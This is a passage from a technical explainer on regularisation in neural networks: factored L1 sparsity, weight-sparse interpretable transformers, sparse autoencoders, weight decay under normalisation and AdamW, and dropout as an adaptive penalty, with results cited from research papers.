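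In the example above, gradient descent on the factors multiplies each one by about 0.95 per step, so w shrinks smoothly from 0.03 to about a millionth in 100 steps. It never reaches exactly zero, but removing it makes almost no difference.

In a lasso problem with a known solution, the factored version matched that solution at every penalty strength, while gradient descent on the plain L1 objective never produced a sparse solution. Ziyin and Wang also trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With one weight in 500 left, or about 22,000, the network stayed above 90% accuracy, compared with 93% normally. It was five times sparser than the networks produced by the other methods they compared at this accuracy. Each training step took less than 5% longer.

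*Deep Weight Factorization* (Kolb, Weber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether plain L1 only needs its small weights rounded to zero, using a network with two hidden layers that sorts images of clothing. Even after pruning, the network trained with plain L1 needed twice as many weights as the two-factor version to reach 80% accuracy, and three times as many as the three-factor version. The difference therefore lies in the solution that training finds as well as in the rounding.

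Kolb and colleagues proved that writing each weight w as a product of D factors, with an L2 penalty on the factors, is equivalent to penalising Σ |w|^(2/D), so three factors give an exponent of 2/3. Using more than four factors brought no further sparsity and made training harder. They had to choose the starting values carefully, because a product of several small random numbers is usually tiny, and a tiny weight hardly changes during training.

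Another way to handle an exponent below one is to solve a series of L1 problems. *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) does this for the products of incoming and outgoing weights, giving each connection its own L1 strength, p|z|^(p−1), where z is the product's previous value. With p = ½, a product of 1 gets a strength of 0.5 and a product of 0.01 gets 5, so the penalty on a small connection strengthens as the connection shrinks to zero.

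The group version of the factored method needs only one extra weight per group. Ziyin and Wang used it to select genes in six medical data sets, which averaged about 300 patients and 40,000 measurements each. It beat HSIC-Lasso, an established method for non-linear selection, on five of the six. On one breast cancer data set, its accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 45.6% for HSIC-Lasso and 17.9% for a network with plain L1. The factored model also included a linear part, which does well on such data, so the comparison with plain L1 is not quite fair.

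### What a sparsity pattern costs to describe

A complete description of a sparse network has to say which parameters are non-zero as well as what their values are. There are N-choose-k ways to pick k weights out of N, so naming one of them takes

log₂ (N choose k) bits

When k is much smaller than N, this is about log₂(N/k) + 1.44 bits for each surviving weight.

If 1% of the digit-sorting network's 795,010 parameters, or 7,950, are non-zero, specifying which ones takes about 64,200 bits (44,500 nats), or 8.1 bits per non-zero parameter. BIC's penalty for the values of those 7,950 parameters is about the same, at 43,700 nats. The total of 88,200 nats is below the 138,000 of random guessing, so a sparse network that fitted the labels well enough could beat random guessing, unlike the dense one.

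The pattern's cost is a charge for searching, which AIC and BIC leave out and the sparse prior of Castillo and colleagues includes.

An L1 penalty is a convenient way to get a sparse solution, but its value is a poor guide to how sparse the solution is, and it does not measure how many bits it takes to describe which weights are nonzero. A thousand weights of size 0.1 and a hundred weights of size 1 have the same L1 penalty, 100λ. In the digit-sorting network, describing which weights are nonzero takes about 11,070 bits for the thousand and 1,435 for the hundred.

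### Sparse weights for interpretability

Researchers who want very sparse networks often fix the number of non-zero weights directly instead of using an L1 penalty. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this with small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They hoped that a network with few connections would be easier to understand.

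They trained the models on Python code with AdamW, an adaptive optimiser that includes weight decay. After every step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually over the first half of training, ending at about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

They then looked for the smallest part of each model, called a circuit, that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. At the same overall performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense ones. The quotation-mark circuit had nine connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found that people could make sense of a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones.

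Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth penalty on the number of non-zero weights. It gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity, and strong versions often switched off every weight and stopped the model from learning. This resembles the trap at zero in the two-layer chain.

Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made the models both more capable and easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues note that a larger model has more places to put the same number of connections, and that specifying their pattern takes more bits. In this respect, the number of non-zero weights alone understates what the larger model can do.

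### Sparse activations

Sparse autoencoders are the best-known use of L1 on activations. Researchers train these small networks to reconstruct a language model's internal signals from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The original design used an L1 penalty on the feature activations as a stand-in for the number of active features.

This caused two problems. The first was that halving every activation and doubling the output weights leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty, so repeating this can make the penalty arbitrarily small. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the standard fix, which is to hold each feature's output weight vector at length 1.

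The other problem was shrinkage. Like soft thresholding, the penalty pulls the active features towards zero along with the inactive ones, so the reconstruction comes out too small. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) measured the effect by holding the output weights fixed and solving for the activations that best reconstruct the signal. These activations were larger on average than those the L1-trained autoencoders had produced. Correcting the activations closed only part of the quality gap with TopK, the paper's alternative to L1, so shrinkage was not L1's only fault.

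TopK keeps the k largest activations for each input and needs no penalty, while BatchTopK fixes the count over a batch, so some inputs can use more features than others. Gated autoencoders apply an L1 penalty only to the part that decides whether a feature is present. A separate part estimates the feature's size, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. JumpReLU autoencoders give each feature a threshold and penalise the number of active features. Training them requires an approximate gradient, because a count has no useful slope, and users have to tune the penalty's strength to get the number of active features they want. All of these methods except the gated design control the number of active features directly, whereas an L1 penalty uses the size of the activations as a proxy for it.

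Shrinkage does less harm when the aim is speed, because the network trains with the penalty and can adjust to it. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, added an L1 penalty on activations while training language models of up to 2 billion parameters. In the feed-forward layers of their 1.5-billion-parameter model, a mild penalty reduced the average number of units active for each word or word fragment from 911 of 5,632 to fewer than 30. Average accuracy on seven tests was 46.2% with the penalty and 46.4% without it. The model used more units for informative words, such as place names, than for predictable fragments of web addresses. The penalty reduced the computation needed to run the model but didn't remove any of its weights.

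### Why L1 is less common than L2 in large models

Ziyin and Wang attribute the trouble with L1 penalties in neural networks to optimisation. Weight decay only requires multiplying the weights by a constant at each step, but adding a plain L1 term to the loss does not produce the zeros that are the main reason to use it. Early attempts to compress networks this way did worse than deleting small weights. Writing each weight as a product of factors largely solves the problem.

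Hardware limits are harder to overcome. Graphics processors multiply dense blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. Gao and colleagues cite figures for Nvidia's H100 chip of about 989 trillion operations per second on its dense matrix units and about 60 trillion on everything else. At those speeds, a matrix would need to be more than 94% zeros before skipping them saved time, and in their tests the sparse routines were faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were non-zero. Training also involves dense calculations that sparse weights do not remove. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability.

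Sparse activations suit the hardware somewhat better, because the processor can skip a whole row or column of weights for a unit whose activation is zero. Even so, Cetin and colleagues had to write their own low-level routines, and their 2-billion-parameter model ran only 20.5% faster even though more than 99% of its feed-forward activations were zero.

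## When weight decay stops acting as a penalty

Under plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to an L2 penalty, and therefore to a Gaussian prior on the weights. This interpretation breaks down with two common features of modern training: normalisation layers, which cancel the scale of the weights before them, and adaptive optimisers, which rescale each weight's gradient.

### Weights whose size does not matter

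A normalisation layer rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size. Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, takes each unit's weighted sum, subtracts its mean over the current batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. Layer normalisation does the same across the units of a layer, one example at a time. Both then multiply the result by a learned number called the gain.

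Doubling a unit's incoming weights under batch normalisation doubles both the weighted sum and its standard deviation, so the output stays the same. Such weights are scale-invariant. Dividing them by 100 cuts their L2 penalty by a factor of 10,000 without changing the function, so the penalty does not favour any function over another. The penalised objective has no minimum, because shrinking these weights always lowers it.

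Only the direction of a scale-invariant weight vector affects the output. The zero-mean Gaussian prior corresponding to weight decay makes all directions equally likely, whatever its variance, so changing λ does not change the prior over functions either.

Weight decay still improves networks with normalisation layers. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) traced the benefit to the learning rate.

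### The balance between decay and growth

Let w be a scale-invariant weight vector and ‖w‖ its length. Changing the length does not change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. Doubling w halves the gradient, because the same small change turns w only half as far. The gradient's length is therefore G/‖w‖, where G is its length when ‖w‖ = 1.

Write η for the learning rate and λ′ for the decay strength next to an averaged loss. Each step multiplies w by (1 − ηλ′) and adds a perpendicular move of length ηG/‖w‖. By Pythagoras' theorem, the new squared length is

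(1 − ηλ′)²‖w‖² + η²G²/‖w‖²

Decay shrinks the weights and the gradient steps lengthen them. When ηλ′ is small, the two effects cancel at

‖w‖ = (ηG²/2λ′)^(1/4)

Each step turns w by an angle of about ηG/‖w‖², which equals √(2ηλ′) radians at the balance point. The effective learning rate, η/‖w‖², determines how fast the function changes. Van Laarhoven's paper gives this rate as proportional to √(η/λ) at the balance point, but the paper's own formulas for the length and the rate imply √(ηλ), which agrees with *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023).

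With η = 0.1, λ′ = 0.0005 and G = 1, the weights settle at a length of 3.16 and turn by 0.01 radians per step. Quadrupling λ′ reduces the length to 2.24 and doubles the angle to 0.02 radians. Under a classical penalty, a larger λ′ would give a simpler model, but here it makes the network learn in larger steps. Decay therefore changes the learning-rate schedule. Without it, the weights keep growing and the angle falls to about 1/√(2t) after t steps, or 0.001 radians after 500,000 steps.

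The balance takes about 5,000 steps to establish in this example. The derivation also treats each gradient as mostly noise from the random choice of batch.

### Testing the learning-rate explanation

If the effective learning rate is what matters, the best η should be inversely proportional to λ′. Van Laarhoven found this relationship when training a small image classifier with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10. Resetting the weights to length 1 after every step made λ′ almost irrelevant, except at its largest values.

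*Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) tracked the effective learning rate in a 32-layer ResNet. Without weight decay, it fell tenfold over the first 50 epochs (passes through the data). In networks with batch normalisation, the effective learning rate accounted for nearly all of weight decay's improvement on new data.

Kosson and colleagues tested the idea more directly by removing weight decay, fixing the length of each unit's weight vector, and rotating the vector by the average angle their formula predicts under weight decay.

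| Task | AdamW with decay | AdamW without decay | Fixed length, prescribed angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, accuracy | 92.2% | 91.1% | 92.4% |
| ImageNet photographs, accuracy | 72.1% | 69.3% | 71.3% |
| Web text, loss (lower is better) | 3.18 | 3.21 | 3.18 |

Light retuning raised the ImageNet result to 72.5%. In a translation test, the original decay had been too weak to bring the weights into balance. The prescribed angle was therefore wrong, and the quality score dropped from 34.6 to 20.0 until the angle was retuned. On these tasks, controlling the angle was enough to recover the benefit of decay.

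### Adam and decoupled weight decay

Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Weights with small gradients then move about as fast as those with large gradients. If the loss includes an L2 penalty, Adam divides the penalty's gradient, λ′w, by the same estimate.

Suppose two weights both equal 1, λ′ is 0.01, and their gradients have typical sizes of 1 and 0.1. Plain gradient descent shrinks both by 0.01η per step. Adam shrinks the first by 0.01η and the second by about 0.1η, so the weight with larger gradients decays ten times more slowly.

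Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, took the decay out of the division. Their optimiser, AdamW, updates each weight by

w → w − η × (Adam's step) − ηλ′w

so every weight shrinks by the same proportion. They proved that no L2 penalty of any strength reproduces these updates when the optimiser scales different weights differently. If the scales were frozen, with s the typical gradient size for each weight, decoupled decay would match the penalty (λ′/2) Σ s w². This is a Gaussian prior that is narrower for weights with larger gradients. But Adam re-estimates s at every step, so the implied penalty keeps changing and depends on the data and the course of training. A prior cannot do that.

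On two image data sets, AdamW had a test error about 15% lower, in relative terms, than Adam with an L2 penalty. Kosson and colleagues reproduced a gap of about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10. With the L2 penalty, the weights in some layers changed direction about 30 times faster than in others, while under AdamW they changed direction at similar speeds in all layers. Forcing these speeds to be equal roughly closed the gap. This suggests that AdamW is better because it spreads learning more evenly across layers, not because its penalty is a better prior.

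### What AdamW minimises

The AdamW update can also be written as

w → (1 − ηλ′) w + ηλ′ × (−Adam's step/λ′)

In this form, each weight is a moving average of Adam's steps over about the last 1/(ηλ′) training steps, divided by −λ′. Adam's steps are rarely much larger than 1 in magnitude, so the weights cannot grow far beyond 1/λ′.

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, made this precise for training on the whole data set at once. Under mild conditions on its settings, if AdamW converges, it converges to a candidate minimum of the unpenalised loss subject to |w| ≤ 1/λ′ for every weight. When the loss is convex, this point is the true minimum within that limit.

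For example, with λ′ = 0.1 and a misfit of ½(a − w)², an L2 penalty shrinks an estimate of a = 2 to 1.82 and one of a = 20 to 18.2. AdamW leaves the estimate of 2 unchanged and cuts the estimate of 20 to 10. The matching prior would be uniform between −10 and 10, so it would not penalise size within that range.

*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) derives a similar limit for Muon, a newer optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole, with equal strength in every direction. With decoupled decay, the matrix can stretch an input by a factor of at most 1/λ′.

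These limits probably matter little in ordinary training, because the noise in small batches makes successive steps largely cancel. Kosson and colleagues' formula gives √(η/2λ′) as the typical size of a scale-invariant weight under AdamW. With η = 0.0006 and λ′ = 0.1, this is 0.055, far below the limit of 10. The formula gives the same size for any data set, so the size of such weights cannot measure the complexity of what the network has learned.

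### Weight decay can lower the training loss

A complexity penalty trades fit for simplicity. The weights that minimise the training loss plus a penalty can never have a lower training loss than the weights that minimise the training loss alone. If weight decay lowers the training loss, it must therefore be helping the optimiser.

In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023), D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text for 50,000 steps, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0006 that fell tenfold over the run. The final training loss was lower with λ′ = 0.1 or 0.3 than with no decay, which reproduced an effect seen in larger models, where the reduction was about 0.02. Training and validation losses were almost equal at every decay strength, so there was hardly any overfitting for a penalty to prevent.

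They then trained without decay but changed the learning rate at each step to match the effective learning rate of the runs with decay, and this reproduced the entire loss curve. For AdamW the relevant rate is η/‖w‖, not η/‖w‖², because Adam has already removed the gradient's dependence on the length of the weights. Decay keeps the effective rate higher, which makes the loss noisier and higher early in training but moves the weights further from their random start. Once the schedule lowers the learning rate, the noise fades and the runs with decay reach a lower loss than runs with neither decay nor the adjusted learning rate. An ordinary L2 penalty inside Adam gave the same benefit, so decoupling the decay was not essential here.

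The matched run worked only with 32-bit numbers. Language models usually train with a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which rounds away any change smaller than roughly 1/510 to 1/256 of a weight. Without decay, the weights grow until many updates are lost to rounding. In a version of the experiment with longer texts and a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay diverged, while runs with decay or 32-bit numbers were stable.

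D'Angelo and colleagues also studied image classifiers that pass over the same data many times. Here decay did reduce the error on new images, but the L2 objective did not explain why. Runs with different early learning rates ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and so the same penalised loss, but their test errors differed. MAP estimation gives no reason to prefer any of these solutions. They propose that decay stops the training loss from reaching zero, so batch noise keeps acting on the network and favours solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to the weights. Their measurements of that sensitivity support this explanation, but it remains a conjecture. Their conclusion that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser goes further than experiments of this size can establish.

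The best decay strength also depends on the length of training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained language models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 20 tokens (words or word fragments) of training text per parameter, validation loss was lowest at λ′ between 0.5 and 1.0, well above the usual 0.1. With 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 did better than 0.3 or 1.0. A fixed Gaussian prior would predict a similar fall, because seven times as much data makes λ′ one seventh as large. The moving-average view also predicts a fall, because a longer run can use a longer memory. The moving-average explanation is more plausible, because a single pass over the data leaves little overfitting for a prior to prevent. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw little benefit from decay in a single pass,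 though it helped when they repeated the data many times.

### Fixing the norm instead

If weight decay works by controlling the length of the weights, an optimiser could hold that length constant instead. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Hyperball, a wrapper for Adam or Muon that fixes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of each weight matrix and each update. On language models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball gained the equivalent of 20–30% in training tokens over versions with weight decay.

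Weight decay has almost no effect when the matrix's norm is reset after each step. Decay shrinks the matrix without changing its direction, and the reset undoes the shrinkage. It only increases the step size by a factor of 1/(1 − ηλ′), or 0.1% when η = 0.01 and λ′ = 0.1. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* proves that the effect of decay vanishes to first order.

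An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training*, confirmed this with their fixed-norm optimiser, MACRO. Adding weight decay changed validation loss by at most 0.001. When they varied the fixed norm over a tenfold range in a 600-million-parameter model, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, stayed between 15.30 and 15.33. The network had compensated for larger weights by learning smaller gains. The norm matters for a classical penalty, but here it made almost no difference.

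*Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) remarks, without testing the idea, that decay may still be useful under a norm constraint because it can pull a model away from a point where training has stalled. The advantage of fixed norms may be an effect of the learning rate. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) attributes Hyperball's behaviour to a larger effective learning rate early in training, and reproduces it by changing only Muon's learning-rate schedule.

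### What a transformer still pays for

Most current language models normalise the input to each attention and feed-forward layer, add each layer's output to a running sum, and normalise that sum before a final matrix turns it into predictions. Few of the weight matrices are scale-invariant on their own, but changes elsewhere in the network can compensate for a change in their size.

| Weights | What makes up for shrinking them |
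|---|---|
| Matrices that read a normalised input | A larger gain in the normalisation layer before them |
| Word embeddings and the matrices that write to the running sum | Nothing, if they all shrink by the same factor |
| Final output matrix | A larger gain in the last normalisation layer |

Engineers usually exempt gains and biases from decay. All the matrices in the table can then shrink together without changing the function, so the L2 penalty again does not penalise any function. Decay still affects training, because shrinking a single matrix changes the output until the gains adjust to compensate.

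If decay also applies to the gains, some true penalties return. One is on the scale of the final scores, which sets how confident the predictions are. Another is on the size of the attention layers' queries and keys, unless the model normalises those too. This penalty discourages attention that focuses sharply on a few words. A third is on the scale of the inputs to smooth activation functions, which, unlike ReLU, change shape with scale. When D'Angelo and colleagues applied decay to the gains as well, the training loss was just as good at λ′ = 0.1 but worse at 0.3, as one would expect if part of the decay had become a true penalty.

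## How dropout turns into a penalty

Dropout randomly sets inputs or hidden units to zero during training and adds no term to the loss. A penalty appears only when one averages the loss over all the random choices, or masks, that training could have drawn.

### The averaged loss in linear regression

Take a linear regression with dropout on the predictors. Because training scales up the survivors, a predictor's value x keeps its mean, but it gains a variance of x²δ/(1−δ). Extra variance in a prediction raises the expected squared error by exactly that variance. The masks on different predictors are independent, so their variances add up, and the averaged loss is

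½ Σ (errors)² + ½ × δ/(1−δ) × Σⱼ Sⱼβⱼ²

where Sⱼ is the sum of squares of predictor j over the observations. This is an L2 penalty with a separate strength for each predictor, λⱼ = Sⱼδ/(1−δ). Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024), in *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model*, trace the result to the original dropout paper of 2014.

The penalty does not depend on the units in which the inputs are measured. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies Sⱼ by a million and divides βⱼ² by a million, so their product stays the same. Dropout therefore does the standardising that Tibshirani had to do before fitting the lasso.

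Dropout shrinks coefficients differently from ridge regression. For three uncorrelated predictors with sums of squares of 100, 10 and 1, an L2 penalty with λ = 10 multiplies the least-squares coefficients by 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09, while dropout with δ = ½ multiplies all three by 0.50. Both fits have 1.5 effective degrees of freedom.

When predictors are correlated, dropout shrinks some combinations of their effects more than others. For example, if two standardised predictors have a correlation of 0.9, dropout with δ = ½ multiplies their shared effect by 0.66 and the difference between their effects by 0.09.

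### A penalty that grows with the data

For standardised predictors Sⱼ = n, so the penalty strength is nδ/(1−δ), which grows in proportion to the sample size. The shrinkage factors above are therefore the same at any sample size. With uncorrelated predictors and δ = ½, the estimate of a true coefficient of 2 converges to 1. Such an estimate is inconsistent, meaning that it does not approach the true value as data accumulate. Clara and colleagues give a similar example with uncorrelated predictors, in which the rescaled dropout estimate is inconsistent unless every true coefficient is zero.

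In ridge regression with a fixed λ and a summed loss, the penalty matters less as the data set grows. Dropout at a fixed δ instead resembles weight decay with a fixed strength λ′ added to an averaged loss, so its influence does not fade. In terms of Hastie's made-up observations, dropout adds observations whose sum of squares is δ/(1−δ) times that of the real data. At δ = ½, the prior has as much weight as the entire data set, whatever its size.

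Knight and Fu's condition that λ/n must tend to zero means that the dropout rate δ must also tend to zero as n grows. To keep the prior worth ten observations, δ would have to be 10/(n+10), which is 9% for 100 observations and 0.1% for 10,000. *Machine Learning's Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (2020) derives dropout from a worst-case problem and proposes a strategy for choosing δ.

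Clara and colleagues point out that the rescaling is partly responsible for the shrinkage. Without scaling up the surviving units during training or scaling down the weights afterwards, dropout gives exactly the least-squares estimate when the predictors are uncorrelated. But when they are correlated, different directions need different corrections, so no single scaling factor makes the estimate unbiased.

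In linear regression, the amount of shrinkage from dropout also doesn't depend on how noisy the outcomes are. In ridge regression with a fixed Gaussian prior, noisier outcomes lead to more shrinkage. Under dropout, the noise variance divides both the misfit and the penalty, so it cancels, and the engineer has to adjust for noise by tuning δ.

There is theoretical evidence that the best drop rate rises with label noise. Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, analysed the training of a network with one hidden layer on labels that came from a second, fixed network plus random noise, using each example only once. With two hidden units, one unit in the fixed network and a learning rate of 1, their formula for the best drop rate early in training gives 9% without label noise, 23% when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, and 66% when the standard deviation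 is 1.

### Generalised linear models

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extended the calculation to generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes and Poisson regression for counts. For one observation with outcome y, the negative log-likelihood in such a model is

A(z) − yz + constant

where z = Σ βⱼxⱼ and A is a convex function that depends on the type of outcome. For logistic regression A(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ). The penalty follows in four steps:

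1. Dropout replaces z with a random value z̃ whose mean is z.
2. The term yz is linear in z, so averaging over the masks leaves it unchanged.
3. The only change is in the first term, so the penalty is the sum over observations of the average of A(z̃) minus A(z). This is never negative, because A is convex.
4. Approximating A by a parabola around z turns each difference into ½ A″(z) times the variance of z̃.

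In logistic regression A″(z) = p(1−p), where p is the predicted probability of a yes, and the approximate penalty is

½ × δ/(1−δ) × Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(1−pᵢ) xᵢⱼ² βⱼ²

(One line of the paper gives the variance of z̃ a stray factor of one half, which the final formula rightly omits.)

Because of the second step, the penalty, like any log-prior, does not involve the outcomes, so unlabelled data can help to estimate it. Wager and colleagues used unlabelled data in this way for a logistic regression that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and beat the best earlier results on that data set.

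The sum Σᵢ pᵢ(1−pᵢ)xᵢⱼ² is the curvature of the negative log-likelihood in the coefficient βⱼ. Dividing it by n gives an estimate of the Fisher information for that coefficient. Wager and colleagues therefore describe dropout as an L2 penalty applied after rescaling each predictor by its Fisher information. In *Information Geometry of Dropout Training*, Kimura and Hino (2022) also conclude that dropout in neural networks amounts to a penalty that depends on the Fisher information.

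If one ignores correlations between predictors, the curvature is also one over the squared standard error. The penalty is then ½ × δ/(1−δ) times the sum of the squared ratios of each coefficient to its standard error. Like the marginal likelihood penalty, and unlike the L2 penalty, it depends on how precisely the data determine each coefficient, but it grows much faster with precision than the marginal likelihood penalty does. For a weight of 1 with a posterior width of 0.1 and an N(0, 1) prior, the classical penalty is 0.5 nats for size plus 2.3 for precision, while the dropout penalty with δ = ½ is about 50. With 100 times as much data, the classical penalty rises by 2.3 nats and the dropout penalty rises to about 5,000.

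### Rare features

Because of the factor xᵢⱼ², a coefficient adds nothing to the penalty on observations where its predictor is zero. Suppose that a word appears in 40 of 1,000 documents, and that the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 whenever the word appears. With δ = ½, a coefficient of 1 on that word adds 0.95 to the penalty. The same coefficient on a word that appears in every document, with predicted probabilities around 0.6, adds about 120, whereas an L2 penalty adds the same amount for both words.

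Wager and colleagues add that the penalty is small only if the model is confident whenever the rare feature is active, which usually requires the feature to appear alongside others that favour the same prediction.

They tested the idea on simulated data in which 50 rare features, each active 4% of the time, carried all the signal. Another 1,000 features were always active but useless. With 75 training examples, a typical rare feature was active in only three of them. Over 100 runs, with both methods tuned as well as possible, logistic regression with dropout correctly classified 73% of the test cases that had an active rare feature, against 66% with an L2 penalty. Over all test cases, dropout classified 55% correctly and L2 53%. The data were designed to favour dropout, so the simulation confirms the mechanism but does not show how often real problems resemble it.

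### The exact penalty for large weights

The parabola in the fourth step is only accurate for small changes in z, but dropout with δ = ½ either removes a predictor's contribution or doubles it. In *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, Helmbold and Long (2015) analysed the exact penalty for logistic regression and found that it behaves quite differently from this approximation when weights are large.

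The table shows the penalty for one example with x = 1 and δ = ½, when all other weights are zero. The L2 penalty is w²/8, with its strength chosen to match the dropout penalty for very small weights.

| Weight | L2 penalty | Dropout, by the parabola | Dropout, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.098 | 0.097 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 0.083 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 0.002 | 0.35 |

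As the weight grows, the exact penalty levels off at δ ln 2, or 0.35 here, whereas the parabola wrongly suggests that it falls back almost to zero. When the weight is huge and the prediction is correct, the loss is nearly zero if the mask keeps the feature and ln 2 if the mask drops it, because without it the model gives each answer a probability of one half. If the feature is non-zero in only 4% of the examples, the average penalty cannot exceed 0.014.

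This limit matters because a model with all weights at zero has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69, and no penalty. A penalty above ln 2 therefore rules a model out as surely as an infinite one, because the zero model always has a lower total. An L2 penalty exceeds ln 2 once the weight is large enough, but the dropout penalty on a single weight never reaches it.

With two weights, the penalty depends on whether they push the prediction in the same direction. On an example with x = (1, 1) and δ = ½, the penalty is 0.23 for weights of (2, 0), 0.16 for (2, 2) and 0.66 for (2, −2). It is lower for (2, 2) than for (2, 0) because the second feature can make up for the first when the mask removes it. By contrast, an L2 penalty is twice as large for both (2, 2) and (2, −2) as for (2, 0). When the weights push in opposite directions, the dropout penalty grows without limit as they get larger, reaching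 4.7 at (10, −10).

The penalty is not convex, because it is 0.35 at (10, 0) and (0, −10) but 2.15 at their midpoint, (5, −5). The sum of the loss and the penalty is still convex, because it is an average of convex losses, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A subset-selection penalty or an L1 penalty on a factored network does not guarantee this.

However, the total may have no minimum. Helmbold and Long proved that, for a finite set of possible examples, dropout has a unique solution only if every feature sometimes points to the wrong answer. If a feature is never wrong when it is non-zero, its weight grows without bound. With an L2 penalty, a solution always exists. The dropout penalty is also not the negative logarithm of any proper prior, because it stays bounded along an infinitely long strip around each axis and the implied density therefore has an infinite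 integral.

### Data that suit dropout and data that do not

Helmbold and Long also built data sets on which one method succeeds and the other fails. The first has two features and three kinds of example, all labelled "yes": (10, −1), (1.1, −1) and (−1, 1.1). Equal positive weights classify everything correctly, and an L2 penalty with λ′ of 1/50 or less finds such a solution. But when dropout removes the first feature, two of the three kinds of example push the second weight down. With δ of one third or more, dropout misclassifies at least a third of the data.

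In the second data set, the first feature almost always predicts the label correctly, but it is sometimes so small that it needs a large weight. Dropout with δ up to ½ makes no errors. An L2 penalty with λ′ between 0.01 and 1 keeps the weight too small and misclassifies at least a seventh of the data. Plots for an L1 penalty with λ′ = 0.01 showed the same pattern as L2 on both data sets.

In a third example, one feature is right 90% of the time. Each of the others is right only slightly more than half the time, but a majority of them is always right. With a weak enough L2 penalty, the trained classifier follows that majority. Because the weaker features constantly conflict, dropout with δ = ½ relies too much on the single good feature and is wrong at least 10% of the time when there are more than 125 features.

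These cases are artificial, and each result holds only for a range of settings, but they show that the dropout rate δ is not interchangeable with the L2 penalty strength λ. Dropout suits problems where a few strong features determine the answer, while an L2 penalty suits problems where many weak features must be combined.

### One hidden layer

If a network has one hidden layer and dropout acts only on its hidden units, the output is a linear regression on those units. For squared error the penalty is then exact again. Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout*, give it as a sum over hidden units of the squared outgoing weights times the unit's average squared output. In the notation used here, for a network with a single output, it is

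½ × δ/(1−δ) × Σⱼ vⱼ² Σᵢ aᵢⱼ²

where aᵢⱼ is the output of unit j on example i and vⱼ its outgoing weight.

Unit j contributes vⱼaᵢⱼ to the prediction, so the penalty depends on this contribution and not on how the network divides it between incoming and outgoing weights. A ReLU unit that contributes 6x for positive x has the same dropout penalty whether its weights are 1 and 6 or 2 and 3.

But the penalty depends on how many units produce the effect. The table compares three ways of producing a total effect of 4, with λ = 1 for L1 and L2 after rebalancing, and δ = ½ for dropout on a single example.

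| Arrangement | L1 | L2 | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit with an effect of 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Two units with effects of 2 | 5.7 | 4 | 4 |
| Four units with effects of 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The dropout penalty is lower when the network's output is spread over more hidden units, whereas the L1 penalty encourages the network to use fewer. Duplicating every hidden unit and halving the outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged but halves its dropout penalty.

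Clara and colleagues review several results of this kind. For matrix factorisation (Cavazza and colleagues, 2018) and for linear networks with one hidden layer (Mianjy and colleagues, 2018), averaging over the masks leads to a penalty on the nuclear norm, as an L2 penalty on the weights does. The two penalties are not the same, though. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the hidden layer has r units, the smallest possible dropout penalty per example is

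½ × δ/(1−δ) × (nuclear norm)² / r

The penalty reaches this minimum only when all r units contribute equally. Increasing the width from 100 to 1,000 units therefore cuts the smallest dropout penalty for the same function to a tenth. AIC would penalise the wider network more, and the smallest L2 penalty for the function would stay the same.

Arora and colleagues obtain a squared path norm as the penalty for ReLU units when the input distribution is symmetric and has the same variance in every direction. This norm uses squared weights, whereas Nakhleh and Nowak's path norm uses absolute weights. Splitting units lowers the squared path norm but not Nakhleh and Nowak's. Arora and colleagues also bound the network's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well it can fit random labels, in terms of the penalty.

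### Deeper networks

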